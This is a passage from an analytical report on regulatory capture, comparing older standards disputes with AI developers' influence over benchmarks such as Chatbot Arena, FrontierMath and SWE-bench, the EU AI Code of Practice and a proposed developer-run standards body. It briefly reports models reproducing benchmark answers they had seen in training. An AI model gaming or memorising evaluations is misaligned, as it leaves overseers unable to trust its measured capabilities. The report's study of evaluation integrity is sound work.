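Allied's intent and actions are clear enough, but it is less clear whether the result went against the public interest. There was scientific evidence that the tubing was dangerous in a fire, and when the NFPA finally allowed the tubing in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three stories. The steel companies may well have been right about taller buildings, but they also kept the tubing out of low ones, and they relied on people who had not come to weigh the evidence.

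### Microsoft and the national votes

At ISO and the IEC, countries vote rather than companies, which should make it harder for one company to pack a vote with its supporters. In 2007 Microsoft wanted both bodies to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ISO and the IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun backed, and some governments were beginning to ask for open formats.

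Ecma, an industry standards body, adopted Microsoft's format in December 2006 and then submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, for a "fast-track" vote, in which countries judge a finished text instead of drafting one. Approval required two-thirds of the votes from countries that participated fully in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes against. When the ballot closed in September 2007, ISO counted 53 percent in favor by the first measure and 26 percent against by the second, so the format failed both tests.

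The contest had also reached the national committees that decide how each country votes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee just before it voted yes. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting in favor, and said this was against its policy. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result, though its stated reason was that one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

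ISO's procedure gave the losing side a second chance. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, delegates settled most of about a thousand proposed corrections in a single batch vote. Countries then had 30 days to change their positions. This time the format got 75 percent, with 14 percent against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals in August, and no court reversed the result. The two bodies published the standard in November 2008, almost two years after Ecma had adopted the text.

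The charge of capture is weaker here than against M&M. Microsoft's rivals also lobbied hard, and a public description of the format most offices already used was valuable. Countries that changed their votes could point to changes in the text. The Swedish episode shows that Microsoft's side deliberately tried to sway the vote in one country, but it doesn't establish that the final standard was worse for the public than a rejection would have been.

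### When one company is enough

M&M needed only a chairman who could interpret the code alone, a society whose reputation gave his opinion weight, and a victim who would not see the letter for months. It did not need to win a vote. A standards body for frontier models would probably also have positions that let one person interpret the rules. Whoever decides whether the standard test setup includes a developer's memory features could, without a vote, change a score as much as the choice between ARC Prize's two harnesses did, from 62.7 to 99.9 percent.

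Open membership can also be enough to allow capture if few people normally attend. Fewer than 3 percent of the NFPA's members voted on the plastic conduit proposal. Assuming all 230 steel votes were against it, the proposal would have won by 390 to 164 without them, and by 390 to 319 with only Allied's 155. Allied therefore needed the other companies' 75 votes, but at $435 each it could have brought another 75 people itself for about $33,000.

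The voting threshold changes how many recruits a company needs. The table assumes that the regular voters split 390 to 164, that a tie fails and that exactly two-thirds passes.

| Votes needed for approval | Recruits needed to block a popular proposal | Recruits needed to pass an unpopular one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 226 | 227 |
| Two-thirds | 32 | 616 |

A two-thirds rule makes a bad standard much harder to push through, but it also makes a good one easy to block. Under that rule, Allied's own recruits would have been almost five times the number needed to block the plastic conduit. A company that wants no testing standard at all would therefore find it easiest to pack a meeting in a body that insists on broad agreement.

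A company needs allies when it has to win over several separate groups, such as national delegations or categories of members. Microsoft had business partners in many countries, so it could look for allies among companies that already depended on it. Frontier developers also have customers and suppliers, some of whom might sit on a committee as independent users. A coalition of equals is harder to hold together unless all its members gain from the same rule, as steel producers did when they agreed to oppose plastic. Four developers might agree just as easily on a rule that burdens start-ups or one that shortens testing for everyone, but they would be unlikely to agree on a scoring method that lowers one developer's ranking.

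### What can stop them

A competitor with money and a reason to look closely is a good guard against a company acting alone. IBM and Sun helped force Microsoft into a second round, but did not stop it there. Competition does much less if all the companies on the committee want the same weak test. None of them then has a reason to challenge the result, as Carlon did, and the people who bear the risk may not know that the committee exists.

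Customers can also ignore a captured standard. In 2014 the British government chose OpenDocument over Microsoft's Office Open XML for sharing editable documents, even though ISO had approved both. Carlon's customers could not ignore the electrical code, because so many places had made it law.

Courts held ASME and Allied liable, but only after many years. Both plaintiffs were manufacturers that had lost sales, which gave them a claim under antitrust law. If developers agreed on a test too weak to find a dangerous model, the people endangered by that model would usually have no such claim. The developers could also lobby Congress together for the same weak test, with the antitrust immunity that Allied sought but didn't get.

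The penalty can also fall mostly on the standards body rather than on the company that benefited. M&M and Hardin's employer together paid $800,000 to settle, while ASME faced a $7.5 million judgment. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented in the Hydrolevel case, thought this plainly unfair. The majority replied that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that the prospect of paying damages would make it do so.

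### Could a body manage without industry experts?

One remedy is to keep people with a financial stake off the committee. The usual objection is that they are often the people who understand the subject. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code alone and relied heavily on volunteers from industry and government. Powell feared that heavy liability would lead the society to stop answering questions.

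The NFPA case supports this objection. Manufacturers, contractors, utilities and testing laboratories all served on the association's panels, and one of these panels approved Carlon's product. Recruits brought in for their votes then overturned that decision. A ban on industry experts would have removed people from the panel without keeping out the recruits.

Expertise did not protect Hydrolevel, though. Hardin knew enough to write a wrong answer that looked right, and the employee who signed it did not check it. The same could happen on a committee for frontier models if it relied on members with ties to developers without checking their work. But excluding all of those members would leave the committee with too few people who could spot a bad technical argument.

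ASME kept its volunteers and began publishing the technical questions it received along with its answers, so that competitors and other engineers could read them. When it reviewed the answers, it found and corrected technical errors in a few cases.

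## How much have AI developers shaped the tests and rules applied to them so far?

In several cases, an AI developer has had a better position than anyone else in a test or in the drafting of a rule. That alone isn't capture, which also requires intent and a shift away from the public interest. No AI case so far has evidence as explicit as the M&M executive's boast about getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for the company.

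### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project in 2023 and became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote, leaving ties aside, is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead a little over 51 percent.

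The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers broke this assumption by testing many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publishing only the best result. Their data covered two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The start-up Reka had one private version, and academic labs had none.

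Every score contains some luck, good or bad, because it rests on a limited number of votes. A developer that submits many versions and keeps the best will usually keep a lucky one. If the error in a score has a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly what the paper's margins of error imply, the better of two identical versions will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

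Singh and several colleagues at Cohere, a smaller developer, tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, correctly points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can drop the lower score still benefits from noise. LMArena's better argument is that the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of luck gradually fades. It estimates the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also objects to a simulation in the paper whose results depend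 on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* weakens its own case by giving the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

Private testing also gives developers an advantage that new votes don't remove. When the versions really differ, the developer learns which one the Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps developers find their best model. It benefits everyone else only if the qualities that win votes on the Arena also make a model better at other work.

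Testing more private versions also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by another model, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the Arena itself. LMArena also says the paper counts only 8.8 percent of the Arena's activity as open models, and puts the true figure at 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models, though. The paper separately gives 29.7 percent for models with published weights, which brings its total to 38.5 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

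LMArena denies favoring anyone. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it says any developer could test as many versions as the system could handle. By its count, which includes image models, Cohere itself had nine private tests in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere entered its versions on the main leaderboard only for their experiment. Both accounts may be true, because a policy open to every developer can still mostly benefit those that know about it and have dozens of versions to test.

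LMArena did change some of its practices. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes without any announcement, while the official list of retired models named 47. By September 2025, LMArena was keeping a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. It now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. But it did not adopt the two demands that would have restricted large developers most. It still shares private results only with the developer, who can withdraw a version, and its policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. Singh and colleagues had suggested a limit of three at a time.

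I think this is unequal influence rather than capture. Large developers benefited more from the Arena's rules than small ones did, but the paper doesn't show that any of them asked for those rules. Singh and colleagues think the problems may have emerged gradually from design choices and concessions to large developers.

### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

A contract gave OpenAI special rights to FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days. The research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25 percent of the problems. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

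The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided ordinary online editing tools to keep the problems secret, without realizing that an AI company had most of them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still unfinished, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before the o3 launch.

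In a reply to the forum post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that not informing contributors had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI has denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, having them is useful. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can compare dozens of experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, while a competitor that has to ask Epoch for a result gets only one number at the end. However, Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was genuine and saw no reason for OpenAI to lie about it, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test on unseen problems.

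OpenAI got a copy of the test and control over when the public learned who had paid for it. That is a serious conflict of interest, but nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI chose easier problems or interfered with what Epoch published about other models. The evidence doesn't show that the test got worse, so the case falls short of capture. Epoch promised to disclose such arrangements in future, and by June 2026 it stated on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI had funded the test and had exclusive access to part of it.

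A major update that month also corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems. Keeping a test secret protects it but also prevents most outsiders from finding its errors.

### Two coding tests that OpenAI stopped recommending

Anyone can inspect SWE-bench, which has the opposite weakness. It takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks a model to change the code so that it passes hidden checks. The original 2023 version contained many unfair problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, as part of work on its own safety framework (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Developers soon quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores with almost every new model.

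On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly because the hidden checks demanded a particular function name or some feature that the problem never mentioned.

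OpenAI checked only problems that its own model had failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole test. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If the rest were all sound, a model that had never seen the answers would probably score about 84 percent at most. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, which left SWE-bench Verified little room to measure further improvement.

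OpenAI also had evidence that models had seen the answers. It used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so after getting little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI may have had a competitive reason to retire the test, since it no longer led on it. The 80.9 percent was Anthropic's score, for Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI published examples that others could try, and its own model did no better in them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the test "Flawed", after a separate review.

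OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, while engineers working in groups of five found 249. That is 27 percent of the public tasks by the first count and 34 percent by the second.

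The retraction is dated July 8, and according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that week. The timing is a little awkward, but others had found similar problems. An outsider who checked every task estimated in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable, and said the test's maintainers never answered. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

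OpenAI was probably right both times, and keeping a broken test would have served the public worse, so it would be odd to call this capture. But the same company cleaned up the first test, promoted it, declared it no longer useful, recommended a replacement and then withdrew that recommendation. It could do this because it could afford to put five or six engineers on each doubtful task, and because no committee existed to keep the old test in force or choose a new one. If a law had imposed a duty based on a SWE-bench score, OpenAI's audit would also have been a good argument for suspending that duty, and the companies subject to it would have been best placed to produce the next audit.

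### The European code of practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI matters more than any of these tests, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025).

Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had structural advantages and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies said to have had privileged access. Corporate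 Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting came to an end. By then, most participants had little opportunity left to respond. The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that the groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration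 in EU institutions.

There is a reasonable case for talking to developers separately, since they would have to carry out the tests and some of what they know about their models is confidential. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Those barriers would have favored large companies even without separate meetings.

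The Code's passage on outside testing shows how hard it is to trace anyone's influence on the text. External evaluation was Measure 16 in the second draft, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The final Code of July 2025 kept it, but a developer may do without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could find nobody qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A developer could therefore treat a week of API access as appropriate.

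These gaps suit the developers, but they also have innocent explanations. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and testing for biological knowledge requires different access from testing for deception. To show capture, someone would have to match a company's request to a change in the text and then explain why the change was bad for the public. The campaign groups have good evidence of the requests and meetings, but not that these led to this particular wording.

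Most large developers signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that it did not control the drafting, though it may still have obtained some of the changes it wanted.

CEN and CENELEC's joint European committee on AI standards has drawn similar criticism. Campaigners found in January 2025 that just over half its members came from companies or consultancies. Under ANSI's criteria in the United States, no single interest could hold that large a share of a voting body. But the count groups together chip makers, small software firms and independent consultants, who don't all want the same standard. It also counts people, while national standards bodies cast the final vote. A better measure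 would be who wrote the drafts. The committee has had little effect on frontier evaluation so far.

### What developers did about bad results

A developer has less need to influence a test if it can ignore the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, tries to measure how often developers ignore results. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

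Casper and his colleagues kept 211 unfavorable findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The team then looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the problem and explicitly tied to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent.

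The share of warnings that developers didn't act on is probably lower than 86 percent, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Companies can have good reasons to stay silent, since describing a repaired safeguard in detail may help people attack the next one. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace.

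Governments took little binding action on the findings. The study found only one case, though 40 of the 211 findings had some uptake in policy. Unreported action is a less plausible explanation here, because binding government action usually leaves a public record.

The study is conservative in one respect, because it used the developers' frameworks to select findings and so might have left out reports about dangers that no framework mentions. This choice also makes the result more embarrassing for the companies, because they had themselves described these kinds of hazard as worth worrying about.

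In most of the study's cases there was no rule for a company to influence, so the study isn't evidence of regulatory capture. It does suggest that a shared testing standard would change little if it only required the results to be published. Aviation and drug regulators can require a company to respond to a finding and then check the fix, and the Belfer Center recommends similar formal procedures for AI.

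### Which forms of influence have the best evidence?

Developers have influenced testing through their control of access, information, money and drafts, and by withdrawing support from tests. The evidence is strongest for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that, as of September 2026, most third-party evaluations had not included access to a developer's live internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies also frequently update a system without letting outsiders assess it again. Evaluators described similar problems to NPR, which calls the relationship a "lopsided power dynamic" in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

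Some of these complaints come from people who would benefit from more access. But METR's June agreement with OpenAI had the same features, and developers don't dispute that they decide who sees what. These decisions directly affect results, because evaluators cannot report on systems they never saw. Access has improved in some cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI's November agreements go further than its June one.

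Developers' access to test data comes next. Epoch has confirmed what OpenAI received, and the estimates of who got the Arena's data rest on a large sample. How much this access raised anyone's scores is less certain, because the most striking figure, the doubled win rate, comes from a different test.

The evidence on withdrawal is clear, because OpenAI itself announced its decisions on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and explained its reasons in detail. But it covers only one developer, and other reviewers found many of the same faults, so both benchmarks might have lost their standing anyway.

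The FrontierMath contract is the best-documented case of a developer's money shaping a test. OpenAI paid Epoch for ownership and, for a while, confidentiality. This case can't show whether money has also made any evaluator's findings milder, because Epoch remained free to publish whatever scores it measured.

Evidence of developers' influence is weakest for drafting, even though theory and the older standards disputes suggest that drafting should matter most. Developers plainly take part in it. In May 2026, OpenAI published advice for third-party evaluators that it hoped would "help inform emerging standards". OpenAI stressed that the harness can change a model's performance, and it made the same complaint against ARC Prize two months later. The point is correct, so an evaluator could adopt it without being influenced by anyone. The European case involved far more meetings and lobbying papers,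 but there is still no proof that a particular request produced a particular sentence. Only a Senate subcommittee's questioning revealed who had helped write the boiler letter, and nobody has yet questioned the drafters of the European Code in that way.

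## How would a standards body run by the developers share out influence?

In the cases so far, developers mostly tried to shape tests and rules that somebody else issued. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to issue their own through a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA and helps run it, but its rules bind every member, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The plan for SAFA keeps the industry's role but does not include government supervision.

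### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By April 2026 every major developer except xAI belonged to it, as Thomas noted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026).

The Forum's launch announcement limited membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and contribute to joint work. Evaluators and customers don't meet the first condition, so they can't join. The announcement left the charter, board and funding to the founding companies.

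The Forum publishes technical reports on testing and safety, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum cannot fine a member or delay a release. Thomas says it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. xAI did not join and continued to sell its models.

### From a student's proposal to SAFA

Thomas, then at Harvard Law School, proposed in April that Congress give the Forum those missing powers. Every AI company above a certain size would have to join, and a new agency would supervise. A developer whose model scored too high on a test for biological risk would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company.

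*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June policy paper and called it FARO. OpenAI and Anthropic also published frameworks that month. Around the same time, export restrictions forced Anthropic to disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both episodes. The risk of losing a product this way gives developers a good reason to prefer written rules.

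On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the leading developers would fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. The body would test models and write the benchmarks that determine which ones count as frontier. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved effective, submission could become a condition of offering a model in the United States.

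Accounts of the review period differ. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says developers submit a model up to 30 days before release, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) says at least 30 days. Only the first version would let a developer limit testing to 10 days.

Kahn lists an unusual range of supporters. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI who usually opposes regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for such a body under the SEC.

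That plan stalled because the draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. In effect, this let the three companies propose the content of any law that might follow.

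OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

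SAFA does not appear to have started as of December 4, 2026. One news aggregator reported a formal launch, but neither the companies nor an established news outlet seems to have confirmed it. Most of what is known about the plan therefore comes from anonymous sources in September, and the founders may have changed it since.

The White House Accord now has deadlines. On December 3 the White House said that the six signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If SAFA opens after those dates, its founders will already have chosen their own auditors and controls, and SAFA could find it awkward to reject either.

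### What SAFA would decide

Most of the detail below comes from 李, who summarizes The Information's report.

| Decision | Plan as of September 2026 | Undecided or unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count as frontier | SAFA writes the standards and benchmarks | Where the line lies |
| Whose models come first | Probably not Meta's or those of many open-model developers | Who may join, and how |
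| Who tests | SAFA supports third-party testing before release | Whether SAFA also tests, and how it divides the work with CAISSI |
| Who may audit | SAFA certifies audit firms and individual auditors | The criteria |
| What developers report | SAFA sets rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Who sees the reports |
| What earlier promises require | SAFA spells out how to carry them out | What happens to a developer that doesn't |
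| Who runs SAFA | A working group considers candidates for the top posts | Who appoints the board |

The definition of "frontier" would determine who pays for testing and might also determine who gets a vote. Several writers who disagree about much else don't want the members to set it. Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency and start with models trained on at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would leave it to CAISSI. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy also argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that members shouldn't control it. SAFA would have no supervisor to set the definition.

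If SAFA used benchmarks instead of training size, its founders would have more room to favor themselves. They could set the cutoff just below a rival's score, or choose a harness that moves the rival across it. Benchmarks also have an advantage, since a count of training operations is a poor measure of what a model can do.

The power to certify auditors would give developers more influence over evaluators, who already depend on them for access. An evaluator that published a harsh report might worry about renewing its certificate, even if nobody threatened it. Certification could also protect the public from firms that approve anything for a fee. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the people who decide on certification answer to the companies being audited.

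SAFA's work on developers' earlier promises may be its most useful. The developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. To apply such promises, SAFA would have to supply the missing thresholds, and the companies that made the promises would help choose those thresholds.

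The candidates the working group was considering for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISSI. Some of these candidates had not yet been formally approached.

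Barnes or Christiano would bring expertise in testing, but each would have a conflict of interest. Barnes's organization, METR, might need SAFA's certificate, and Christiano would help judge a company whose foundation he helps run. Either could remove the conflict by resigning from the other post. A harder problem to fix is that the founders are choosing the first leaders, who will presumably have a large say in the procedures for choosing everyone else.

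The founders' voting rules are also unreported. If each had one vote and a majority decided, Google and OpenAI could impose a scoring rule that Anthropic opposed, but any founder could probably block a decision by threatening to leave.

### Meta, Nvidia and the open models

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Nvidia's Huang has questioned new rules on AI. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so it could lose sales if rules slowed the training of new models.

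Both companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord five days after The Information's report. The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor and methods, which fits Zuckerberg's position much better than SAFA does. Meta also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it doesn't object to every kind of cooperation.

If SAFA leaves Meta out of its first round, Meta avoids the cost of testing but has no say in the first rules. SAFA could still apply those rules to Meta once a Meta model crosses the threshold. Meta would then have to persuade others to change an existing standard, which is harder than objecting to a draft.

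Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have more to fear. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that these developers will have little part in writing its standards. Hassabis's July proposal included a board seat for the open-source community, but the September accounts of SAFA don't mention one.

A standard could disadvantage open models without mentioning them. The three founders keep their flagship models' weights private, so they can monitor how customers use a model and block dangerous requests. A developer can't do either once it publishes the weights. If SAFA required continuous monitoring, it would in effect ban open release above the threshold. That might be a reasonable response to a model that can help make biological weapons, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors.

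### FINRA's powers

FINRA's authority grew over decades. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely let stock exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC holding powers in reserve. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and those brokers set up FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the industry's rules. Brokers were not generally required to join the association until 1983.

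FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms, whose fees cover its $1.3 billion budget. It inspects and investigates members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

A major change to FINRA's rules needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. Thomas would let an AI body use the process for minor changes to introduce new benchmarks and change test procedures. But a change that looks minor can greatly alter a result, as the choice of harness did on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could release a model under a new scoring rule before the supervisor had finished reading the rule.

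FINRA's board has ten governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who can't have significant business with a member firm. If all 22 vote and a tie fails, a united industry needs two public governors to pass a proposal and one to block it. Thomas wants independent governors on an AI board to outnumber the industry's by two or three. With 13 independents and ten industry governors, the industry would need two independent governors either to pass a proposal or to block one.

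Under Thomas's plan, an independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. He hopes this will produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry reject anyone with a reputation for harsh reports. A deadlock would also hurt the independents, because two empty independent seats would turn their 12-to-10 majority into a tie, unless the outgoing governors stayed until the board approved their successors.

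In April, Thomas wanted one board seat for each member company. By July he preferred elected industry governors, to make it harder for a single company to push rules in its own favor. But elections could strengthen a coalition. Suppose five developers elect three governors, and each developer votes for three candidates. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic support the same three, they win every industry seat by three votes to two.

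### FINRA's record

The National Association of Securities Dealers went through its worst scandal in 1994, when researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the association's own market, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, including seats for the public.

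Complaints about FINRA continue. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring brokerage firms over small investors. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply.

FINRA can label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". It labeled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG works for securities litigation firms, which may benefit from such findings, but it relied on public records that others can check.

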